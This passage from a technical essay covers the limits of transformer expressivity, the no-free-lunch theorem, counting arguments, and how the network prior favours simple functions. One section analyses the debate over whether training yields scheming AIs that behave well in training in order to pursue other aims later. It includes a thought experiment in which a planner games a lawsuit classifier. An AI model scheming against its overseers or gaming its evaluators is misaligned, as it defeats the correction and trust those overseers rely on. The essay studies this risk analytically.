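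Merrill and Sabharwal use completeness to argue that a problem lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. A fixed-depth transformer that solved a complete problem would therefore put the entire class inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most complexity theorists think this can't happen for the classes discussed below, but nobody has proved it.

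| Problem | Complete for | Excluded if |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a route between two points in a directed graph? | $\mathsf{NL}$: solvable with very little memory by a machine that always guesses right | $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NL}$ |
| Solving a set of linear equations when no unknown may be negative; satisfying a set of if–then rules (Horn clauses) | $\mathsf{P}$: solvable in polynomial time | $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{P}$ |
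| Satisfying an arbitrary logical formula (SAT) | $\mathsf{NP}$: solutions can be checked in polynomial time | $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NP}$ |

Merrill and Sabharwal also list general planning, whose difficulty Tom Bylander analysed in 1991. This case does not depend on a conjecture, because planning of that kind is complete for $\mathsf{PSPACE}$, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists have proved that $\mathsf{PSPACE}$ is larger than uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

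These results are consistent with the universal approximation theorem, which allows a new and larger network for each target, whereas here a single network has to handle inputs of every length. For the same reason, the limits don't apply to problems of a fixed size, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that transformers may solve hard problems easily when $n$ is small. The limits also concern exact answers, whereas the attention layers above usually only approximate the best fit, with an accuracy that depends on the data. Suppose the loss is a hundred times more steeply curved in one direction than in another, and the step size suits the steep direction. Then each layer removes only 1 per cent of the error in the flatter direction, and halving that error takes 69 layers.

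More precise arithmetic doesn't remove the limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to precision that it describes as far beyond what is practical. Padding doesn't remove the limit either. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that, under a slightly idealised form of attention, fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that if the precision stays constant instead of growing with the input, such transformers drop to the smaller class $\mathsf{AC}^0$, whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't compute whether most of their inputs are 1.

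### Repeating layers

One way past $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is to let depth grow with the input. A looped transformer does this by repeating a block of layers with the same weights. The route-joining construction then needs about $\log_2 n$ loops, or 20 for a million points, and no new weights. Widening the network is far less efficient. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer of fixed depth stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if its width grows polynomially.

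They also tested this by training ordinary, unlooped transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. According to the line they fitted to the results, doubling the number of shuffles requires 4.8 more layers. A 6-layer network could follow about 23 shuffles, and a 24-layer network about 310. Making a 6-layer network eight times wider raised the number of shuffles it could follow only from about 9 to about 30. The task involves no optimisation, but the results suggest that the limit on serial steps already affects networks of modest size.

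In the padding paper, Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers with polynomial padding that loop on the order of $(\log n)^d$ times can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, the class whose circuits have depth of that order. If $d$ can be any fixed number, the result is $\mathsf{NC}$, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. $\mathsf{NC}$ includes finding a route in a graph, but it includes solving linear equations of the kind in the table and satisfying Horn clauses only if $\mathsf{NC}=\mathsf{P}$, which is another open question.

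Loops also suit optimisers because an optimiser repeats one operation many times. A looped network stores the gradient step once, while a network without loops needs a separate copy in every layer. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports earlier work in which looped transformers imitated iterative learning algorithms with far fewer parameters than standard transformers.

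### Writing out intermediate steps

Language models can also take more steps by writing text before they answer. In this chain of thought, the model adds each new token to its input and runs another forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that $t$ written tokens are enough to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. The text replaces the machine's tape. Each token records one step, and attention finds the contents of a tape cell by looking up the most recent step that wrote to it.

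The gain from written steps depends on how many the transformer writes. With about $\log n$ steps, it gains little. The 2023 paper placed such transformers within $\mathsf{L}$, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* lowers this bound to $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With a number of steps proportional to $n$, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. About $n^2$ steps suffice to decide whether a directed graph has a route between two points. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$. The constructions assume logarithmic precision and some small changes to standard attention and normalisation. The gain may not require logarithmic precision, since *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with showing that transformers with finite precision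 and a constant number of layers can solve inherently serial problems by writing steps.

Each written step takes a full forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that polynomially many passes through a large transformer are likely to be intractable in practice. A model can save steps by looking ahead. Saparov and colleagues observe that, in the worst case, a model can avoid a wrong turn only by searching within the forward pass before it writes its next move. The alternative is to allow wrong turns and backtrack, as depth-first search does. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that to search this way on a dense graph with $N$ points, a one-layer transformer needs a size (attention heads times width times precision) of at least order $N^2$, while a two-layer transformer needs only about $N\log N$. With 1,000 points, that is roughly a million versus ten thousand, ignoring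 constants. Each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the model can look before a move.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises results by Xu and Sato that, under certain assumptions, internal loops carry out parallel computation more efficiently than written steps, while written steps that involve random choices are better for approximate counting and sampling.

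### Recurrence, memory and Turing completeness

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and carry a vector from one step to the next, have no fixed limit on running time. With finite precision, though, their memory is fixed. A vector of 100 numbers at 16 bits each holds 1,600 bits, which is enough to mark which of 1,000 places a search has visited, but not which of 10,000. A network with this memory is a finite automaton with up to $2^{1600}$ states, however long it runs. An external memory that the network can read and write removes this limit as long as the memory can grow. Looped transformers can work similarly. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* describes a 2023 construction in which the input holds both a program and the memory it uses, and the loop executes the program.

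A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program that a Turing machine can. Proofs that a network is Turing-complete have to assume unlimited memory and running time, but they do so in different ways. The recurrent network of Bournez and colleagues stores its tape as the base-4 digits of a single number. A 32-bit number can hold only 16 such digits, so simulating a long computation needs ever more precision. According to Merrill and Sabharwal in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, early proofs for transformers also assumed infinite precision and, in some cases, ordinary network stages of arbitrary power. They conclude that practical transformers are not Turing-complete. The chain-of-thought proof needs only logarithmic precision, but it uses the written text as memory, and that text would have to grow without limit.

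Real models can't meet that condition. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum text length. If each token stood for one machine step, the model could simulate at most 256,000 steps, which a processor running a billion simple instructions a second completes in about a quarter of a millisecond. A language model can do more useful work per token, since a forward pass involves a lot of computation, but the Turing-completeness proof doesn't establish how much more.

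### When a search has to try every candidate

The gradient step and the route search both use structure in their problems. By contrast, there is no obvious structure in the problem of finding, for a given whole number $n$, the whole number $k$ below $n^{0.7}$ for which $k^2$ leaves the largest remainder on division by $n$. For $n=100$, the candidates run up to 25. The best is 14, because $14^2=196$ leaves 96. Its neighbours 13 and 15 leave 69 and 25, so trying a number close to the best one gives little guidance on where to look next.

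A short program can solve the puzzle with a loop that tries each $k$ in turn and keeps the best so far. For $n=2^{30}$, about a billion, the loop runs $2^{21}$ times, or about 2.1 million. A feedforward network can't return to an earlier layer, so it needs a separate copy of the squaring-and-dividing circuit for every candidate. If the copies run one after another, the network has millions of layers. They can instead run side by side, which needs little depth because 21 rounds of pairwise comparison find the best candidate, but the network still contains 2.1 million copies. Doubling the number of digits in $n$ raises the number of copies to $2^{42}$, or 4.4 trillion, so the size of the network grows exponentially with the length of its input.

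A transformer can avoid the extra weights by assigning each candidate to its own padding token, since it uses the same weights at every token. It still has to do all the computation, and the input needs 2.1 million tokens for the smaller version of the puzzle. Writing out one candidate at a time would take about eight times the 256,000 tokens in the example above. A recurrent network needs to store only $n$, the current $k$ and the best candidate so far, but it has to run 2.1 million steps, or 4.4 trillion for the longer number.

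These figures apply only to networks that copy the loop. A network could use a shortcut instead if one exists, but we can't tell whether one does from the number of candidates alone. For example, a maze may have far more routes than the puzzle has candidates, yet joining partial routes still solves it in a few rounds.

### Which optimisers fit where

Practical size leaves each architecture with a different range of optimisers.

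| Network | Optimisers that fit | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, fixed depth | About one gradient step per layer on a small regression problem; shortest routes in graphs of around a hundred points; exhaustive search over a short list | Layers for serial work, width or padding for parallel work |
| Looped layers | Gradient descent with many more steps; shortest routes in larger graphs | Working space for intermediate results, and time |
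| Written steps | Depth-first search with backtracking; any polynomial-time optimiser whose steps fit in the text | Text length, at one forward pass per token |
| Recurrence with external memory | Any search program whose running time is affordable | Time |

Exact searches that have to try exponentially many candidates fit none of these once the input is long. As far as anyone knows, the worst cases of SAT require such a search, and general planning is at least as hard. Loops and written steps help when a search is long and serial, but they don't reduce the number of candidates it has to try.

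The table applies to exact optimisers that work on every input up to a given size. A network could instead look a few moves ahead and rank a handful of candidates by a rough estimate of quality. No theorem in this section rules out fitting such an optimiser into a single forward pass.

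## Why counting possible functions does not give their odds

Some optimisers fit inside a transformer of realistic size, so $A$, the set of weight settings that run one, is not empty. Counting the optimisers among the functions a network can represent does not give the probability that training will produce one. Inferring a tiny chance from their tiny share of those functions, or a good chance from their large number, assumes that training treats the possibilities as about equally likely. This assumption is false for functions, because a learner that treated all functions as equally likely could never generalise from its training data.

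### A learner without preferences

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives $2^3=8$ kinds of bowl. A function labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are $2^8=256$ possible functions. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Only four of the 256 functions fit these results, and they differ on the two kinds it hasn't tried. The last column shows how well the learner does if it predicts that neither will be tasty.

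| Function | Kind 7 | Kind 8 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | not tasty | not tasty | 0 |
| $f_2$ | not tasty | tasty | 1 |
| $f_3$ | tasty | not tasty | 1 |
| $f_4$ | tasty | tasty | 2 |

The learner is wrong about one of the two kinds on average across the four functions, and every other prediction has the same average error. For example, a learner that expects only kind 7 to be tasty makes no errors under $f_3$, two under $f_2$, and one under each of the others. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, every learning method does exactly as well as guessing on inputs it has not seen, when results are averaged evenly over all the functions that might be true.

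The theorem averages over possible truths, but the same arithmetic applies to a learner's own expectations. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all 256 functions still gives equal probabilities to the four that remain. Two of those make kind 7 tasty, so its prediction is fifty-fifty, as it was before the first bowl. This learner does no better than chance even in a very regular world where no oatmeal is ever tasty.

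A learner can avoid this without ruling out any of the functions. For example, it could put a quarter of its probability on "always tasty", a quarter on "never tasty", and spread the remaining half evenly over all 256 functions, which adds $1/512$ to each. After six bad bowls, $f_1$ ("never tasty") has a weight of $129/512$ and the other three remaining functions have $1/512$ each. The learner's probability that kind 7 is not tasty is now $130/132$, or about 98 per cent. Three of the four remaining functions include a tasty bowl, so counting functions would put the chance that at least one remaining kind is tasty at 75 per cent, while this learner puts it at $3/132$, or about 2 per cent.

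Wolpert originally summarised his theorem as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all possible truths as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gives no reason for doing so. In his later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating this assumption. He uses it to show that a method's success depends on how well the method matches the problems it meets. The two sides still disagree about who has to justify what, but neither claims that real problems are spread evenly over all functions. Real networks generalise, so their training can't be giving every function the same probability either.

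### Flexible networks in practice

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it hard to believe that training can reach only a small set of well-behaved functions when the architecture can express far more. Such a limit could have saved the counting argument by shrinking the set of functions to count. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

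| Network | Adjustable numbers | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

The networks learned the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On new photographs they did no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten categories. A larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels assigned to about a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks could still fit the data when random noise replaced the photographs. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, so the networks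 still learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the rest.

They also prove that a ReLU network with two layers of weights and $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. The proof resembles the staircase from the universal approximation theorem. The network uses $d$ weights to place every example at a different point on a line, $n$ thresholds to separate the points, and $n$ output weights to set the answers one at a time. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so 123,072 parameters could memorise arbitrary labels for all of them. Every network in the table has about ten times as many.

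Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this result rules out the smaller space. If training could reach only simple functions, it would have done badly on the random labels, since no simple function fits them. So the networks are flexible in practice as well as in theory. Zhang and colleagues also removed the usual safeguards against memorising, such as a penalty on large weights, and the networks generalised almost as well on true labels. So whatever leads training to functions that generalise doesn't depend on these safeguards.

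A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could fit the true labels and still fail on new photographs.

### Four-digit addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take up this possibility in an essay about AI risk, Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They start with a network that Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are $10{,}000^2=100{,}000{,}000$ possible problems (counting numbers with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of ways to assign a sum to every problem is therefore

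$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.10\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The training set had 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ functions that fit the training data perfectly, or about $2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$. Almost none of them can add. A function drawn evenly from this set gets each unseen problem right with probability $1/19{,}999$. Belrose and Pope couldn't compute the share of functions that get more than half right, because standard software rounded it to zero. But it is easy to find an upper limit. With $N$ unseen problems, there are at most $2^N$ ways to choose which ones are right, and each choice of half or more has a probability of at most $19{,}999^{-N/2}$. The share is therefore below

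$$2^N\cdot19{,}999^{-N/2}<10^{-184{,}000{,}000}.$$

Belrose and Pope report that networks trained on 992 examples of addition generalise to new problems. This would never happen if training picked evenly among the functions that fit the examples. They also report that, with suitable scaling of the initial weights and learning rate, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse. If counting functions gave their odds, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more of the functions that generalise badly.

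Networks do have weight settings that produce the bad functions, and gradient descent can find them if the training objective rewards them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and added a reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53 per cent test accuracy, on a task where chance is 50 per cent. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5 per cent. Belrose and Pope add that the bad networks often lie close to the good one in weight space, but this is harder to judge because their evidence is a two-dimensional picture made with a method that distorts distances.

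A critic might answer that engineers have spent decades choosing architectures and training methods that generalise, so success with addition is unsurprising and is little evidence about properties that nobody has selected for. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that training will avoid every unwanted property. But if careful choice of architecture can make a property with a share below $10^{-184{,}000{,}000}$ routine, that share is almost no guide to how often the property appears.

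### Choosing a chord

These counts assume the principle of indifference, under which every possible outcome gets equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that manufacturers design dice so that it does. Even then, the probabilities depend on how we divide the outcomes. If each face is equally likely, each has a probability of one sixth. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would regularly come to rest on a corner. If we count only two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 per cent chance.

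The best-known example is Joseph Bertrand's chord paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line across the circle) at random. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

We can choose the two ends of the chord at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner, the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is $1/3$. We could instead choose a radius, pick a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. This chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, which gives $1/2$. Or we could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The midpoint must fall inside a circle with half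 the radius, and so a quarter of the area, which gives $1/4$.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating an even spread as a neutral starting point. Some still defend restricted versions. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, allows an even spread only over the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other, but Belrose and Pope don't accept even this.

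For networks, Huemer's rule would favour counting weight settings over counting functions, since the weights determine the function. The two counts can give very different odds. For example, suppose a single unit has two yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be $-1$, 0 or 1. The 27 possible settings compute 13 different functions. Two of these functions are constant, meaning they give the same output for every input. Constant functions make up only 15 per cent of the functions (2 of 13), but 59 per cent of the settings (16 of 27) produce one.

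The choice of range matters too. If $b$ is always 0, only 4 of 9 settings give a constant function. In a real network, the random initialisation fixes this choice, just as specifying how the chord is drawn would, and training then changes the odds again. The next section describes what researchers found when they measured the prior that initialisation produces.

### The dispute over what to count

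Belrose and Pope were criticising the counting argument for scheming in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming AI would behave well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

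Belrose and Pope reply that arguments of this form are unreliable, because the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training data instead of generalising. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorisers and training should produce one, which the addition network shows is false. Carlsmith told them that he relies more on a looser version, in which there are "lots of ways" to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight". They answer that the same could have been said of memorising, and that experience has since refuted it.

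Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisers, agreed in the discussion that followed that nobody should count functions, and said he had never meant to. He thinks people should count programs or weight settings instead, and that the parody then fails. His example is a set of points on a straight line. A great many programs draw the line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other text that does nothing. There are therefore many ways to learn the line, even though there may seem to be only one, compared with many ways to memorise the points.

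For the addition problem, consider all programs of some large fixed length, in a language that ignores anything after the end of the working part. A program that adds always gets all 992 training problems right. A program that reads answers from a stored table gets them right only if 992 particular entries are correct, and if the entries are arbitrary, each has a 1 in 19,999 chance. If the adding code and the table-reading code are equally long, adders outnumber tables that fit by $19{,}999^{992}$ to one, which is more than $10^{4{,}266}$. The table's other 99,999,008 entries can hold anything, but that doesn't make fitting tables more common relative to adders, because an adding program has just as many spare bits that can also hold anything.

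Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the essay, concludes that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent, because a short specification leaves more bits free and so more complete programs contain it. He applies this to a planning system that stores its goal in memory. A specification that contains only "the goal is", and leaves the rest to whatever bits are already there, is shorter than one that contains "the goal is helpfulness", but it would give the system an arbitrary goal. Unlike the entries in the addition table, these bits don't have to match the training data, because a capable planner with almost any goal would behave well in training. On these assumptions, the count that predicts generalisation for addition can also favour schemers.

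Belrose was not persuaded by either kind of count. Counting programs describes Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that weighs every possible program by its length. No physical computer can run it, and gradient descent works very differently. Counting weight settings does concern neural networks, but the claim that more settings produce a model that schemes than one that doesn't is empirical, and nobody in the debate had shown it to be true. Hubinger accepted that a prior derived from neural networks was the right kind to use, but conceded that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from the low-level properties of such a prior.

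Belrose seems to be right about the state of the evidence. Hubinger's correction shows that a sensible count need not predict memorisation, so the parody doesn't refute that count, but the correction doesn't provide the count for scheming. Program length also brings back Bertrand's problem in a milder form, because which individual models count as simple depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the same hypothesis can have a short description in one encoding and a long one in another.

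Commenters on the essay later asked what counting adds when the possibilities are not equally likely. A given lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. A defender of counting replied that one can multiply each possibility by its probability. That is correct, but the difficulty is then entirely in finding the probabilities.

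An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues came up in the same exchange. They trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data, and the agent learned none of them. Byrnes answers that a simple game-playing agent isn't capable of scheming, so the experiment can't test his argument. This is fair, but it also limits how far his argument applies to learned optimisers, because the argument assumes that the system can already plan and is about what it will plan for. Byrnes allows that, other things equal, counting is evidence against training producing a planner at all, since randomly initialised networks can't plan.

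### Goals as things to count

Belrose asked in a forum discussion how anyone had put a measure on the space of possible minds that "isn't totally arbitrary". She added that values might converge when systems train on similar data, as unrelated species sometimes evolve similar bodies. In the essay, Belrose and Pope make a related objection to counting goals. Huemer's rule would let us treat goals as equally likely only if goals explain behaviour, and they think that talk of an AI's goals is usually a summary of its behaviour.

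They make the same argument about a system that clearly searches. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose $N$ plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. By the strict definition used here, this is an optimiser with an explicit objective. But its behaviour depends as much on which plans the language model tends to propose as on that objective. With a very large $N$, they expect it to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to find a plot to prevent lawsuits by taking over the hospital. If they are right, the possible objectives of even a known optimiser are a poor guide to its possible behaviours. This is a thought experiment, though, and a different way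 of proposing or scoring plans could lead to different behaviour.

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to argue that the choice of space is the central issue when counting goals. Counting goals projects a complicated system onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions, as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. One reader objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space unless someone deliberately adds information to favour them. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse may produce legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs because selection favours them. The author accepted that counts can still provide some evidence, but less of it the further the counted space is from the way engineers train these systems.

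The reader's objection has some force, since a property that is rare in every space anyone can think of does seem to need an explanation when it appears. For trained networks, the training data and the loss usually provide one, because they add a lot of specific information. The addition network shows how much effect 992 examples can have.

### One function and a whole class

So far, mostly people who expect bad outcomes have used the count of possible functions, but it can also make those outcomes seem too unlikely. A network can represent an astronomical number of functions, so the chance of getting any particular optimiser may be close to zero, but the chance of getting an optimiser of some kind need not be.

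Toss a fair coin 100 times. Every exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. Yet the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads is about 96 per cent, because so many sequences qualify. For a class $C$ of functions, the probability is the sum over its members,

$$P(C)=\sum_{f\in C}P(f),$$

and the size of the individual terms doesn't determine the total. The number of terms doesn't determine it either. In the oatmeal example, the three functions with a tasty bowl outnumbered the one without and still had only 2 per cent of the probability between them.

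With optimisers there is a second complication, since a class of functions can't capture them. The nine-cell maze function could come from a search or from a table. Let $q(f)$ be the probability that a trained network runs an optimiser, given that it computes $f$. Then, with $P(f)$ now standing for the chance that training ends at $f$,

$$P(\text{optimiser})=\sum_f P(f)\,q(f).$$

Suppose training produces the maze function 90 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the networks that compute it do so by searching. The maze function then contributes $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ to the total. If none of them search, it contributes nothing, although $P(f)$ is the same. So even complete knowledge of which functions training favours would not fully determine the total. It also depends on how "optimiser" is defined. Almost every smooth function qualifies under the behavioural reading, so $q(f)$ is close to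 1 for almost all functions, but it can be zero for the same function under the strict reading.

### What the absence of a pull implies

Expressivity is not evidence against learned optimisers, even if it does not push a network towards them. Evidence against a hypothesis is something we would expect to see less often if the hypothesis were true, and we would see a very flexible network whether training usually produces optimisers or almost never does. Someone who started with odds of one to four on a learned optimiser should still have odds of one to four after hearing that the network can represent nearly any function. The only exception is someone who had doubted that the network could represent an optimiser at all, who should raise their estimate a little.

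Assigning equal probability to every case can't supply the starting odds, because the result depends on how the cases are divided. With two cases, that a network contains an optimiser or that it doesn't, the probability of an optimiser is 50 per cent. Splitting the second case into tables, rules of thumb and mixtures lowers it to 25 per cent, without any new information about networks.

This also applies to Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate, but it can't justify such a low one. For that they need evidence about what training favours, and they mention some briefly. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if–then reasoning hard to implement. They also say that networks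 tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. If the claim about long chains is correct, it would also count against learned optimisers that need many sequential steps, though less against those that compare a few candidates in parallel.

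## How architecture spreads probability over functions

Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random from a known distribution $\tilde P$, usually a Gaussian, and the architecture turns it into a distribution over functions. The prior of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it:

$$P(f)=\tilde P\bigl(\{\theta\in\Theta: f_\theta=f\}\bigr).$$

The larger the region of weight space a function occupies, the higher its prior probability, so a function that requires an exact balance of weights has a low prior. Researchers usually fix a finite set of inputs and a yes-or-no output, so that each function is a list of labels with nonzero probability.

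Now suppose that the network has to fit a training set $S$ exactly. Let $U$ be the set of functions that give every training example its correct label. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing those labels if $f$ is the true function, which is 1 for functions in $U$ and 0 for all others. Dividing by the total gives the posterior,

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(U)}\quad\text{for } f\in U,\qquad P(U)=\sum_{g\in U}P(g).$$

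Conditioning on the data rules out the functions that don't fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If $f$ was a thousand times as probable as $g$ beforehand and both fit the data, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. A learner that repeatedly draws random weights until one setting fits every example samples functions from exactly this posterior. Gradient descent works differently, and the next section discusses how closely it matches the posterior.

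### One unit with two inputs

A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both weights come independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero.

The input $(0,0)$ always gives 0. The outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ depend only on the signs of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each of the four combinations of signs has a probability of 1/4. If both weights are positive, the unit computes OR. If both are negative, it always outputs 0. If only $w_1$ is positive, the output for $(1,1)$ is 1 when $|w_1| > |w_2|$, which happens half the time. The unit copies $x_1$ when that output is 1 and computes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" when it is 0. If only $w_2$ is positive, the same holds with the two inputs and their weights swapped.

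| Function | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Prior | Posterior once (1,1) is labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

Two inputs allow 16 functions, and the unit cannot compute the other ten, including AND. Suppose the learner sees one example, $(1,1)$ with the label 1. Three functions fit it, with a total prior of $1/4+1/8+1/8=1/2$, and dividing their priors by this total gives the last column. For $(1,0)$, the learner then predicts 1 with probability 3/4, because OR and $x_1$ both output 1 there. A learner that treated all 16 functions as equally likely would still give 1 a probability of 1/2. The unit favours OR without being designed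 to, because more of its weight settings compute OR than compute $x_1$ or $x_2$.

### Seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the same kind of count by sampling up to ten billion random weight settings for their seven-input network, which has $2^{128}$ possible functions. Some functions turned up very often, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the chance of drawing even one function twice in ten billion attempts would be about $10^{-19}$. The measured probabilities covered as wide a range as the sample could reveal.

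When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least probable, the function in place $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128}.$$

This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often words occur in a text. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Since $\ln N$ is about 89, the top function has a probability of about 1 per cent and the last one about $3\times10^{-41}$, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. About $10^{19}$ functions, or one in every $2\times10^{19}$, account for half of the total probability. Ten billion draws can only measure the top of this curve, so most of the range is an extrapolation. Changing the variance of the weights, or using a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian, had very little effect on the part that could be measured.

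The functions at the top were simple ones. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs in a row and computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting string. This measure comes from data compression and roughly counts how many new patterns turn up as one reads along the string. It is low for a string of zeros and high for a random one. All the functions with a high probability had low complexity, in line with a bound that Kamaludin Dingle and two of the same researchers had derived for a wide range of input–output maps:

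$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the measured complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound sets only an upper limit on a function's prior probability, so a simple function can still have a low prior. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, point out that the bound does not explain why networks are biased. It implies only that a map that strongly favours some outputs must favour simple ones. The proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute this length in general, and nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity.

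### Simple in which language?

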